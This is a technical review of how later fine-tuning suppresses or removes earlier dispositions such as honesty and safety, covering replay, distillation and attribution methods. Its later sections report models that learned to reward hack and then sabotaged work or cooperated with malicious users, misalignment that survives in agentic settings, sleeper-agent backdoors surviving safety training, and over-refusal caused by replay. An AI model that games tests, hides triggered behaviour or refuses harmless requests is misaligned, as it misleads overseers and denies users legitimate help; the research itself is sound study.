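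## Whether an overwritten disposition is gone or only suppressed

Bottman and Oblomkov's model still seemed to represent the truth internally after it had learned to bluff, so a low honesty score doesn't show whether later training removed an earlier disposition or only suppressed it. The difference matters because a suppressed disposition may return after very little training, whether or not the developer wants it back.

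Researchers can test for this by retraining the model. Suppose a model that never had the disposition needs $n_{\text{new}}$ steps to reach some level of honesty, while the overwritten model needs $n_{\text{again}}$ steps from the same starting score. The saving is

$$1 - \frac{n_{\text{again}}}{n_{\text{new}}}.$$

A saving near 0 suggests that the disposition was removed, and a saving near 1 suggests that it was nearly intact. Hermann Ebbinghaus measured human memory similarly in 1885. Researchers can also test the model in other contexts, such as tool use, or look for the old behavior's internal representation. These tests can disagree, since a model may represent the truth without tending to state it. An ordinary score can miss all of this. For example, Liu and colleagues found different flip rates in models with the same final preference.

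### Spurious forgetting

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) studied drops in performance that a little retraining reverses. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on ten examples that gave it the identity of an absolutely obedient agent. Its safety score on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 100% to 0%. They then trained it on ten refusals written by the original model, and the score rose to about 99%.

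Ten refusal examples can't contain everything the original safety training taught. But a model with no earlier safety training might also learn to refuse from ten examples, and a model that refused everything would score just as well on AdvBench.

Their experiment with invented biographies has a better control. They pretrained a model on facts about 100,000 fictional people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. To see what remained, they retrained each checkpoint on the questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. A model that had lost the facts would have scored close to zero. Instead, accuracy returned to nearly 100% for the checkpoints in the first 150 steps, and to 96% for the last checkpoint.

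Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model kept its knowledge but lost "task alignment", the learned way of applying that knowledge to a task. The changes in the weights support this. The first 150 steps moved the weights along nearly the same directions as the original question training had, apparently undoing it, while later steps moved them mostly along other directions.

This result is less reassuring about dispositions than about facts. Honesty is a way of using knowledge, so it is more like what the model lost than what it kept. The models trained for warmth mostly kept their knowledge but lost some of their honesty. But the experiment also suggests that such a loss may be easy to repair.

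### How new training can hide old learning

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found that a model can partly recover forgotten facts without being retrained on them. They taught a model two sets of facts, A and B, whose answers came from different halves of the list of possible answers. They then trained it on new facts whose answers all came from B's half. Recall of A collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and later declined slowly.

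Their explanation starts with what the facts have in common. Let $h_a$ be the model's internal state when it retrieves an old fact $a$, let $\alpha$ measure how much structure all the questions share, and let $\bar\delta$ be the average error gradient on the new facts. Early in training, the state changes at a rate of approximately

$$\dot h_a = -\alpha\,\bar\delta.$$

The right side is the same for every old fact, so all the old states shift together. Suppose the correct answer to an old question scores 5, its closest rival in the same half scores 2, and the best answer in the other half scores 1. A shared shift that adds 6 to every score in the other half puts a wrong answer on top, 7 to 5. But the correct answer still outscores its old rival 5 to 2, so undoing the shift would make it the top answer again. Only changes specific to that fact can reverse the 5-to-2 ranking, and these build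 up slowly.

The shift can also shrink by itself during further training. The network rescales each internal state to a fixed length, so a large shift shared across facts leaves less room for the details of each one. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shift interferes with them, and training reduces it.

Palit and colleagues tested this on OLMo 2 1B by removing the single strongest direction from the update to each weight matrix. This restored most of the lost recall, while removing a random direction of the same size made no difference. Without the edit, recall partly recovered when the new facts concerned invented people with randomly assigned details, but never recovered when they concerned real products, whose type hints at the manufacturer. In the product case, the shared shift kept helping the model guess the new answers, so training never reversed it.

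If dispositions behave the same way, a preference stage whose preferred answers all agree with the user could suppress an older habit of correcting mistakes as long as agreement lowers the loss. This is speculative, because Palit and colleagues tested only facts.

### Elasticity and the pull of pretraining

Elasticity is a proposed tendency for fine-tuned models to move back toward the behavior they learned in pretraining. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, derived it from data compression. An ideal code uses $-\log_2 p$ bits for a text the model gives probability $p$, so a model that predicts text better also compresses it better. A compressor of limited size that has to make room for new data saves the most space by continuing to compress its largest dataset well.

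Let $D_1$ be the pretraining data, $D_2$ the much smaller alignment data, and $D_3$ a small amount of new data. Write $l$ for the size of $D_3$ relative to $D_2$, and $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ for the normalized compression rates on $D_1$ and $D_2$. Ji and colleagues proved, under certain assumptions, that

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\left(\frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right),$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". If the pretraining data is a thousand times as large as the alignment data, new data should disturb what the model learned from alignment roughly a thousand times as much.

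One test, of resistance, used three checkpoints saved during SFT, each of which was trained on answers written by another. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, though the smallest difference was only 0.1719 against 0.1721. The earlier checkpoints' answers may simply have been easier to predict, which would also lower the loss.

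In the rebound experiments, models were trained on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more of the safe or positive examples started with higher scores, fell faster and ended lower. The faster fall isn't surprising, because a model further from its new target has larger errors to correct, but this doesn't explain as easily why those models ended lower. The initial fall was also faster in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining.

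The theorem is weaker evidence about the order of stages than it may seem. It describes one model fitted jointly to all three datasets, whereas fine-tuning normally uses only the newest data, and it does not include the order of training. It also can't explain why safety training survived in Plaut's experiments while helpfulness training did not, since the two datasets were nearly the same size. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption about how probability is distributed across the data needs testing, and that they did not check elasticity across all of pretraining and alignment.

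### Traces that remain after behavior returns to baseline

Huang and colleagues found rebound in both directions, since models trained to misbehave also returned quickly to their earlier behavior when trained on benign answers. "Resisting alignment" therefore describes only part of the effect.

Returning a model to its baseline score didn't erase the earlier training stage in one set of experiments. Researchers trained models toward a behavior, reversed it until the score matched the original model's, and then repeated the first kind of training. The longer the first stage had been, the faster the behavior came back. This held for safety, misalignment and the tone of film reviews.

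Their formula for alignment dynamics offers an explanation. In its simplest form, the driving force is

$$F_{\text{drive}} = \sum_i \left(\pi^+_i - \pi^-_i\right)d_i,$$

where $\pi^+_i$ and $\pi^-_i$ are the chances that aligned and non-aligned answers continue with token $i$, and $d_i$ is that token's share of the training data. Suppose half of a model's answers are safe, with ten equally likely openings, and the safety data always uses one of those openings. If unsafe answers never use it, the driving force is 0.1. After safety training and its reversal, half of the answers may again be safe, but 60% of the safe ones may now use the trained opening. The driving force is then 0.6, although the safety rate hasn't changed. The rebound force would offset only about 0.14 of this if the unsafe answers also have ten equally likely openings.

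Measurements on Gemma 2 2B are consistent with safety training leaving a trace after it is reversed. In one run, the average log-probability per token of the original safe answers was −1.376 in the starting model. After safety training and its reversal, it was −1.152 if the safety training had lasted 128 steps and −1.041 if it had lasted 1,024. Huang and colleagues say that a pull toward pretraining is compatible with these differences but doesn't explain them. The log-probabilities alone might reflect wording instead of safety, because all the safe answers came from Qwen3 8B, but retraining was also faster when measured by the safety score. The experiments used only SFT, so DPO and reinforcement learning may leave different traces.

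### Behavior that survives in another context

A later stage can also change a disposition in one setting and leave it active in another. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models on some of Anthropic's coding environments. The models learned to reward hack, earning reward by exploiting flaws in the tests instead of solving the tasks. They then also misbehaved on unrelated evaluations, for example by sabotaging work and cooperating with malicious users.

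Preference training on chat-like prompts then reduced misalignment to zero on chat-like tests. But *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained on agentic tests. Preventing the hacking, making the safety training more diverse, and inoculation prompting all worked better. Inoculation prompting, which here meant telling the model during training that the hacks were acceptable, reduced the misalignment by 75–90%.

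The chat training may have had no effect on the model's behavior in the agentic setting, rather than suppressing a disposition there. The success of more diverse training fits this simpler explanation. The result still shows that good behavior in chat is poor evidence that a disposition is gone.

Attempts to reproduce the broader misalignment have had mixed results. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS models in similar environments. The models often learned to hack, but broader misalignment was inconsistent. In the Olmo models that had learned about the hacks from synthetic documents, overall misalignment was 5.7–12.8%, and much of it came from a single test of willingness to frame a colleague. Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*,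 trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B without such documents. Both models learned many hacks but showed essentially no broader misalignment. Neither study added chat-based preference training afterward, so neither tests whether that training would have left agentic misbehavior in place.

Dubiński and colleagues did test later benign training, using SFT on GPT-4o. They combined insecure code, which causes emergent misalignment, with ordinary helpful conversations, then asked questions that had nothing to do with code. Some prompts told the model to format its answer as a Python string, which resembled the insecure-code data. The misalignment rates, in percent, were:

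| Training | Ordinary prompts | Python-string prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% insecure code and 10% benign data, mixed | Below 0.4 | 25.0 |
| 20% insecure code and 80% benign data, mixed | Below 0.4 | 22.3 |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 benign examples | 0.1 or less | 0.41 |

Mixing mostly hid the misalignment, whereas benign training afterward came close to removing it. The 0.41% amounts to about ten answers across three training runs. The study wasn't designed to compare mixing with sequential training, so the amounts of data may not match, but the difference in results is very large.

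Inoculation prompting can likewise leave misbehavior behind a cue. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions. When they repeated the inoculation prompt in later tests, the model gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if it had been trained on another model's answers and 11.6% if it had been trained on its own. In a similar experiment on DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate fell from 18.4% to 3.1% when the training answers included reasoning. The same answers with the reasoning removed gave 6.3%, so most of the drop may not be due to the reasoning. MacDiarmid and colleagues tested their models without the inoculation prompt, so the reported 75–90% reduction doesn't rule out a similar effect.

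### Deliberate triggers and accidental ones

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues showed that harmful behavior deliberately trained to appear only after a trigger could survive later supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. They did not measure how often ordinary training creates such conditional behavior. Because a deliberate trigger sharply separates the harmful behavior from the model's other behavior, safety data without the trigger may barely affect the harmful behavior. A persona or principle stage normally has no such trigger, so ordinary later training may overlap with it much more.

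A disposition can become tied by accident to a format or subject that its training data shares. This applies to good dispositions too. For example, honesty learned from single-turn chats might survive in such chats after a later stage has weakened it in long conversations or tool use. To test this, researchers could compare a model that went through the honesty stage with one that skipped it, using both prompts that resemble the original honesty data and unfamiliar ones. They could then give both models the same small amount of honesty training. If the first model were more honest only on the familiar prompts, or learned honesty faster during this training, the later stage would have left part of the disposition in place.

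## Replay and other ways to protect earlier training

Developers can protect an earlier disposition during later training instead of recovering it afterward. The most common method is replay, which mixes examples from earlier training into the new data. This adds the gradient of the earlier loss to the updates, which counteracts changes that would undo the earlier behavior.

### The two signals in replay

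Experience replay trains the model to repeat the answer in the old example, just as SFT does. Dark experience replay uses distillation instead: it trains the model to match the scores that an earlier checkpoint gave to every possible next token. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, put both signals into one loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{CE}\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \beta\,\text{CE}\big(f_\theta(x_r), y_r\big) + \alpha\,\text{MSE}\big(f_\theta(x_r), z_r\big).$$

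Here $f_\theta$ gives the model's scores, $(x, y)$ is an example of the new task, $(x_r, y_r)$ is a replayed example, and $z_r$ holds the starting model's scores on the replayed example. CE is the SFT loss averaged over tokens, and MSE is the average squared difference between scores. The coefficient $\beta$, which is unrelated to DPO's beta, weights the replayed answers, and $\alpha$ weights distillation.

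Suppose the starting model opens its answer to a harmful request with a refusal 60% of the time. If the replayed answer is a refusal, the CE term keeps pushing that probability toward 100%. The distillation term has no effect at first, because the scores already match. If the new task lowers the probability to 40%, distillation pulls it back toward 60% and no further.

### Six task orders

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado fine-tuned chat versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on three harmless tasks in a row, using all six possible orders. The tasks were completing Python code, summarizing German news and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples, and the replay runs added the same 500 safety examples to every task, about 9% of the data. Of the safety examples, 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal, and 150 paired a harmless request that looked harmful with a helpful answer.

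The harmful-compliance rates on 240 requests, in percent, were:

| Task order | Mistral, no replay | Mistral, both signals | Llama, no replay | Llama, both signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, summaries, science | 76.2 | 6.2 | 43.3 | 0.8 |
| Summaries, code, science | 74.6 | 6.7 | 52.1 | 1.2 |
| Code, science, summaries | 73.8 | 6.2 | 33.8 | 0.8 |
| Science, code, summaries | 62.5 | 8.8 | 27.9 | 0.8 |
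| Summaries, science, code | 67.1 | 8.3 | 24.6 | 0.8 |
| Science, summaries, code | 57.9 | 8.3 | 19.6 | 2.1 |
| Average | 68.7 | 7.4 | 33.5 | 1.1 |

Harmful compliance started at 52.1% for Mistral and 5.8% for Llama, so without replay every order made both models less safe. The outcome was worst when science questions came last. On Llama, science training added 5 points to harmful compliance when it came first, but 13 and 22 points when it came last, so its final position can't be the whole explanation. The earlier tasks seem to have made the model easier to push toward compliance.

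Training on code alone also caused the damage. Three rounds, with a third as much data in total, raised harmful compliance by 17.5 points on Mistral and 22.9 on Llama.

Replay also made task order matter much less. The gap between the best and worst orders was 18 points on Mistral and 32 on Llama without replay, but less than 3 points on either model with both signals.

### What each signal costs

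Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also measured over-refusal, using 500 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. They compared all the combinations of signals on three of the six orders, with these averages in percent:

| Training | Mistral, harmful compliance | Mistral, over-refusal | Llama, harmful compliance | Llama, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 52.1 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 72.4 |
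| No replay | 69.6 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 11.1 |
| Answers only | 1.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 77.2 |
| Distillation only | 46.7 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 74.9 |
| Both | 7.1 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 72.3 |

Replaying answers nearly eliminated Mistral's harmful compliance, but the model then refused two-thirds of the harmless prompts. Distillation slightly more than reversed the damage from fine-tuning and raised refusals of harmless prompts by only 5 points, but Mistral still complied with almost half of the harmful requests.

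Distillation trained the model to match the starting model, so it preserved the starting model's faults. The replay set contained only harmful requests that the starting model had already refused, so those responses needed no correction. On Llama, distillation preserved the starting model's refusals of nearly three-quarters of the harmless prompts.

Answer replay protected earlier training, but it also left the model far more cautious than it had been. The replayed answers came from a public safety dataset rather than from Mistral's original training, so replay in effect added new safety training throughout the later tasks.

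Using both signals instead of answers alone reduced Mistral's over-refusal by only 6 points and raised its harmful compliance by 6 points. The combination looked better on XSTest, a separate set of 250 harmless prompts, where over-refusal fell from 28.0% to 17.3% on Mistral and from 24.9% to 10.5% on Llama. In two of the orders, making the replay set half harmful and half harmless also reduced Mistral's over-refusal on the main test, by 11 and 15 points, while harmful compliance rose by 6 points and 1 point respectively.

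None of this would have been visible from scores on the three tasks. Mistral's final code score, for example, was between 53.2 and 54.1 with every method. The contrast between answers and distillation appeared again in repeated runs of one order and in a single test on Gemma 2 9B, though automatic judges scored all the answers.

### Why the refusal direction did not predict safety

Researchers can also check whether safety training has survived by looking inside the model. Subtracting a model's average internal activity on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones gives a "refusal direction". Earlier research found that removing this direction from a model's activity almost stops it from refusing. The direction would be a convenient test of safety if models that kept it also stayed safe.

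Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, by contrast, found that how well their Mistral models kept the original direction did not track how safe they were. They compared each model's direction with the original, using a similarity score that equals 1 if the direction hasn't changed. The score was 0.74 for the least safe model, which had ordinary fine-tuning, and 0.72 for the safest, which had answer replay. Distillation kept the direction almost intact, at 0.98, but also left most of the harmful compliance in place.

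The researchers also removed each Llama model's current refusal direction, which eliminated 71% of refusals after distillation but only 6% after answer replay. The refusals after answer replay must have depended on something this direction didn't capture. It might be a different layer or several directions at once, since the researchers examined only one layer of each model.

### Replay compared with other continual-learning methods

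Distillation should work better when the earlier checkpoint is already safe. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, tested this by first training the base model of Llama 2 7B on 10,000 safety examples. They then fine-tuned it on school mathematics, film-review classification or Python code, with replayed safety examples equal to 5% of the new data. They compared dark experience replay with several other methods from continual learning, the study of how to train one model on a series of tasks:

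| Method | How it protects safety | Harmful compliance after math (%) | After reviews (%) | After code (%) | Math accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | – | 66.0 | 6.2 | 46.4 | 24.8 |
| Dark experience replay | Matches the safe model's scores on safety examples | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 22.0 |
| Refresh learning | Replays safety examples, with a brief unlearning step before each update | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 22.0 |
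| A-GEM | Removes the part of an update that conflicts with safety examples | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 22.6 |
| Learning without forgetting | Matches the safe model's internal states on the new data | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 20.4 |
| MagMax | Merges the weight changes from both stages | 16.0 | 2.2 | 9.3 | 22.8 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | Penalizes changes to weights that matter for safety | 44.8 | 1.6 | 8.7 | 23.8 |

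The three methods that stored safety examples kept harmful compliance below 2% on every task. With a safe teacher, distillation no longer had the weakness it had on Mistral.

A-GEM applies the gradient argument from earlier almost literally. If the gradients of the old and new losses have a negative dot product, it replaces the new gradient with

$$g_{\text{new}} - \frac{g_{\text{new}} \cdot g_{\text{old}}}{\|g_{\text{old}}\|^2}\, g_{\text{old}}.$$

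With the earlier values of $g_{\text{old}} = (2, 0)$ and $g_{\text{new}} = (-1, 3)$, the result is $(0, 3)$. To a first approximation, the step no longer raises the old loss, and the model can still learn from the rest of the gradient.

This works less well if the new data directly opposes the old behavior. When Alssum and colleagues made 10% of the math data harmful, the harmful-compliance rate rose to 16.6% with A-GEM, compared with 5.8% when they mixed in safety examples with their ordinary answers and 2.3% with dark experience replay. With 20% harmful data, the rate rose to 55.6% with learning without forgetting but was only 3.5% with dark experience replay. Even with 30% harmful data, dark experience replay kept the rate to 4.8%.

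Replay didn't need many examples either. With 10% harmful data, mixing 50 replayed examples with 5,000 new ones kept the rate at 3.5%, compared with 2.3% for 250 replayed examples. But over-refusal was still 14.4% with replay, compared with 1.3% for ordinary SFT. Some of this may be a habit from the original safety training that distillation preserved. Refusal is a fairly narrow behavior, so preserving a more varied disposition may take more than 50 examples.

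### Whose answers to replay

The original training data is often unavailable, in which case the developer has to create something to replay. Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, compared several options while teaching new facts to three chat models with about 4 billion weights. The average loss on five general benchmarks, in percentage points, was:

| What the model replayed | Loss |
|---|---|
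| Nothing | 28.1 |
| Nothing, but with a penalty for departing from the original model on the new facts | 20.6 |
| Text that the original model wrote without any prompt | 9.2 |
| A dataset's answers to general instructions | 7.5 |
| The original model's own answers to the same instructions | 3.1 |
| The same answers, matching the original model's full probabilities | 2.4 |

All the methods taught the new facts about equally well. The choice of prompts and answers mattered much more than whether the model copied tokens or matched probabilities. Without replay, the model's answers to instructions shrank from 190 words to 20, and a penalty computed on short factual answers couldn't prevent this. DPO's reference model has the same limitation.

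*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports similar results. A tiny model learned four tasks in sequence, including addition and sorting, and forgot none of them when it replayed examples it had generated itself. Matching probabilities again worked slightly better than repeating tokens.

As in the on-policy experiments, training a model on its own answers causes less forgetting than training it on answers from another source, but the model's own answers also contain its existing faults. They suit a developer who is satisfied with the earlier checkpoint, while fixing those faults requires better answers and means accepting more side effects.

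The amount of replay may matter more for abilities than it did for refusals. Shi, Kou and Zhou used as many replayed examples as new ones. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), two replayed examples in each batch of 32 reduced forgetting of a reasoning skill but did not prevent it when later training used a high learning rate.

### Protection without replay

A developer can also penalize the model for departing from a reference model during SFT, as the older form of preference optimization does. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared such a penalty with mixing in 5% ordinary, harmless conversations. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on four kinds of subtly harmful data. With neither defense, an average of 18.8% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The penalty reduced this to 1.6%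 and the harmless conversations to 2.2%. Choosing harmless conversations that misaligned models predicted especially poorly reduced it to 1.0%.

However, the penalty could stop the model from learning anything that contradicted its earlier training. When Kaczér and colleagues swapped the meanings of arithmetic symbols, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30–38% accuracy, but fine-tuning with the penalty reached at most 1%. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, which were new to the model but didn't contradict what it knew. So a strong penalty could protect a persona during unrelated training, but might block a later stage that is supposed to change it.

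Lowering the learning rate when the loss is high may also help. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* that, under certain assumptions, the forgetting in one small step is at most roughly proportional to $\eta\sqrt{L}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $L$ the current loss. They therefore made the learning rate inversely proportional to $\sqrt{L}$, so it halves when the loss is four times as high. When Qwen3 4B learned facts about invented authors, this reduced the drop on TruthfulQA from 13.9 points to 2.6, with almost no effect on how well it learned the facts. This is one of the few direct results on a test related to honesty, and the method required no data from earlier training.

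Weight averaging combines checkpoints from before and after a stage. In the one-weight example, the average of the checkpoint after stage A (0.8) and the final one (−0.64) is 0.08, close to the best compromise of 0. The effects of averaging are less predictable in real networks. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, found that blending a base model with its chat version recovered much of the calibration lost in post-training. For Llama 3.1 8B on difficult science questions, a blend of 70% chat version and 30% base model cut the calibration error from 0.320 to 0.065 and raised accuracy from 29.1% to 33.0%. But toxicity increased with the base model's share, since averaging also brings back what post-training had removed.

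In the experiments by Prashant and colleagues, by contrast, averaging made forgetting worse. General benchmark scores on Qwen3 4B fell by 15.7 points with averaging, compared with 9.6 with ordinary SFT. Given these results and MagMax's mediocre ones, weight averaging looks worth testing but too unreliable to depend on.

For a preference stage, the developer can leave out the pairs most likely to cause damage. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) excluded pairs in which the two answers differed greatly in length or the reference model already strongly preferred one of them. They also avoided pairs whose vocabulary resembled that of general tasks. DPO on a full set of harmlessness preferences lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on general benchmarks by 5.4 points, while DPO on a selected 5% lowered it by 0.9. A random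 5% lowered it by only 1.1, so most of the benefit came from training on less data. Selection made more difference to how well the model learned the preferences, with accuracy rising 10.8 points on the selected pairs and 7.0 on the random sample.

This kind of selection can make it harder to teach a new disposition. If the reference model strongly prefers flattery, the method would discard the pairs that reward honesty over flattery.

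A developer who has all the data at the start can mix it into one stage, which removes the question of order. Methods like ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT do better than sequential training in chat, but Plaut's joint training on safety and helpfulness produced results close to those of both sequential orders.

### Replay for honesty

Replay for honesty has had one fairly direct test, with poor results. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on general-knowledge questions, mixing in a small share of data that taught it to say "I don't know". They then evaluated it on five tests containing both answerable and unanswerable questions.

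With replay, the model apparently learned to say "I don't know" to almost everything. The gap between how often it declined unanswerable questions and how often it declined answerable ones fell from 31 points to 6. Its average F1 score for recognizing unanswerable questions rose from 52% without replay to 64% with it, but a model that declines every question gets 66.7% if half of them are unanswerable, and this model scored between 66.9% and 69.3% on four of the five tests. This is the same over-refusal that answer replay caused on Mistral.

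Training for honesty after the general-knowledge questions worked better. The gap was 33 points when a separate final stage used SFT on the "I don't know" data, and 37 points when it used DPO. Those stages may have used more honesty data than replay did, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing. The largest gap, 43 points, came from restoring selected weights to their pre-fine-tuning values and then adjusting them slightly. Classifiers could still distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions using the fine-tuned model's internal activity, which suggests that fine-tuning had mostly suppressed honesty rather than removed it.

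To protect honesty more broadly, a developer would probably have to replay contrasting cases. The replay set would need questions the model can't answer alongside similar ones it can. It would also need conversations in which a user wrongly objects alongside ones in which the user is right, or the model may learn never to change its mind. It would need both tasks the model completed and tasks it failed, to keep the model's reports about its own work truthful. The examples should also cover long conversations and tool use, since single-turn questions about a constitution did not stop cheating in Khursheed and colleagues' coding tasks.

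The best signal may differ between parts of honesty such as calibration and resisting mistaken users. Distillation suits calibration if the teacher is a checkpoint from before calibration declined. Hu and colleagues found that post-training raised Gemma 3 12B's calibration error from 0.02 to 0.53, and distilling from the later checkpoint would preserve that overconfidence. If no checkpoint reliably resists mistaken users, as Yang and colleagues' sycophancy rates suggest for three open models, the developer would have to replay better answers instead. No published experiment appears to have replayed such a mixture during a character or preference stage.

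## How to attribute a behavioral change to a stage

A developer who finds that a finished model has become less honest needs to know which stage to repair. Four comparisons can help, and each answers a different question:

| Comparison | Models compared | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Successive checkpoints | The model just before and just after a stage | How much the score changed during that stage, given everything before it |
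| Leaving a stage out | The finished model and one trained without the stage | How much the final score depends on the stage, including its effect on later stages |
| Swapping two stages | Two models trained on the same stages in opposite orders | How much the order matters |
| Changing one dataset | Two models whose training differs in a single dataset | How much that dataset matters, with everything else in place |

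Only the first comparison is possible without new training, but a single training sequence can't separate a stage's own effect from effects inherited from earlier stages. Liu and colleagues give this as their reason for using five training paths. The comparison of SFT-only Gemini with the released version had a related limit, since it left out every later stage at once and so measured only their combined effect.

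Leaving out a stage also reduces the total amount of training, so a developer may want to replace it with the same amount of neutral data. If the later preference data came from the model's own answers, the developer must either reuse the original pairs or generate new ones with the altered model. Reusing the pairs isolates the stage's effect on the weights, while generating new ones also captures its effect on the later data.

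### An invented example

Suppose a developer trains five versions of a model and measures the percentage of honest answers:

| Stages | Honesty score |
|---|---|
| SFT | 70 |
| SFT, then character training | 66 |
| SFT, then preference training | 64 |
| SFT, then character, then preference training | 52 |
| SFT, then preference, then character training | 58 |

In the pipeline that ends at 52, honesty falls 18 points from its starting score of 70. Comparing successive checkpoints attributes 4 points to character training (70 to 66) and 14 to preference training (66 to 52). But the model would have ended at 64 without character training, so leaving that stage out attributes 12 points to it. Leaving out preference training still attributes 14 points to it, because removing the last stage gives the previous checkpoint.

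The two leave-out figures add up to 26, which is 8 more than the actual fall. Those 8 points are an interaction. Alone, character training costs 4 points and preference training costs 6, which would make 10, but together they cost 18. In terms of the scores, the interaction is

$$52 - 66 - 64 + 70 = -8.$$

This could happen if character training made the model slightly more flattering and preference training then amplified the flattery. As the earlier formula for sycophancy showed, preference training adds much less flattery when the model rarely flatters users to begin with.

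The extra 8-point drop occurs only when both stages are run. Comparing successive checkpoints attributes all of it to preference training because that stage ran second, while leaving out one stage at a time counts it twice, once for each stage. The developer could split the 8 points equally, as the Shapley value from game theory does, bringing the totals to 8 points for character training and 10 for preference training. These totals add up to the full drop, but the equal split is only a convention, and removing character training would not raise the score by 8 points in any of these pipelines.

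No single number measures character training's contribution. A developer deciding whether to drop it from this pipeline needs the 12-point figure. The 4-point figure measures how much damage was visible before preference training began. Swapping the stages recovers 6 points and shrinks the interaction from 8 points to 2, but it doesn't show which stage caused the damage.

To narrow the cause further, the developer could replace one of the character datasets, much as Blank and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected answers within a DPO stage. They should then rerun preference training, since most of the damage from character training appears only after that stage.

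### Sampling error and training seeds

These differences may also be noise. If the developer tests each checkpoint on 500 separate prompts, the 95% margin of error on the fall from 70% to 66% is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{500} + \frac{0.66 \times 0.34}{500}} \approx 0.058,$$

or about 6 percentage points, so the 4-point fall could easily be chance. The 12-point cost of character training is well outside its margin, but the 6-point effect of order is borderline. The interaction combines four noisy scores, so its margin is about 8.4 points, and even an 8-point interaction would not be firmly established. Reducing the margin on the 4-point fall to 2 points would take about 4,200 prompts per checkpoint.

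Training also adds variation, because rerunning a stage with a different random seed, which changes things like the order of the examples, produces a slightly different model. If repeated character-training runs from the same SFT checkpoint have a standard deviation of 2 points, the margin of error for a single run grows from about 6 points to 7, and it would still be about 4 with unlimited prompts. Only more training runs can reduce that remaining error.

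A developer who wants to know when one particular model became less honest needs only that model's checkpoints. To find out whether character training generally has this effect, they need several runs with different random seeds. Leaving out an early stage always requires new training, so a single altered run may differ from the original partly by chance.

### Changes that averages hide

Testing the checkpoints from before and after a stage on the same prompts usually reduces the sampling error and shows which answers changed. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) count two kinds of change in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. Forgetting, $F$, is the share of questions that the model answers correctly before a stage and incorrectly after it. Backward transfer, $B$, is the share that changes from incorrect to correct. The average score changes by $B - F$, so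 large changes in both directions can cancel out.

For example, a fall from 70% to 66% might mean that 6% of answers became dishonest and 2% became honest, or that 19% became dishonest and 15% became honest. With $n$ shared prompts, the margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{F + B - (F - B)^2}{n}}.$$

With 500 prompts, the margin of error is 2.5 points in the first case, so the fall is probably real, and 5.1 points in the second. Yet the stage changed far more of the model's behavior in the second case. For example, it might have taught the model to admit ignorance more often but also to give in to mistaken users.

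On multiple-choice tests, some of these changes are only guesses that came out differently. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or picks at random among $k$ options. There is then one lucky guess for every $k - 1$ wrong ones, so at accuracy $a$ the share of lucky guesses is $(1-a)/(k-1)$. Their estimate of forgetting due to chance is

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1 - a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1 - a_{\text{after}}),$$

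which they subtract from $F$, counting any negative result as zero. If accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on a four-option test and no answers improve, $F$ is 10%. Before the stage, 6.7% of the answers were lucky guesses, and 30% of those is 2%, which leaves 8% as real forgetting. (The paper gives about 6% for this example, which doesn't match its own formula.)

The correction probably removes too little. It assumes that a question the model guessed right is only as likely as the average question to be answered wrong on a second test, but guessed answers are wrong more often. A model with 70% accuracy on four-option questions can reliably answer 60% of them and guesses the rest. If it took the same test again with no training in between, 7.5% of its answers would go from right to wrong. The correction would subtract only 3 percentage points, and the remaining 4.5 would look like forgetting. A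 simple safeguard is to test one checkpoint twice and count how many answers change. This also works for honesty tests with free-text answers, which have no fixed number of options.

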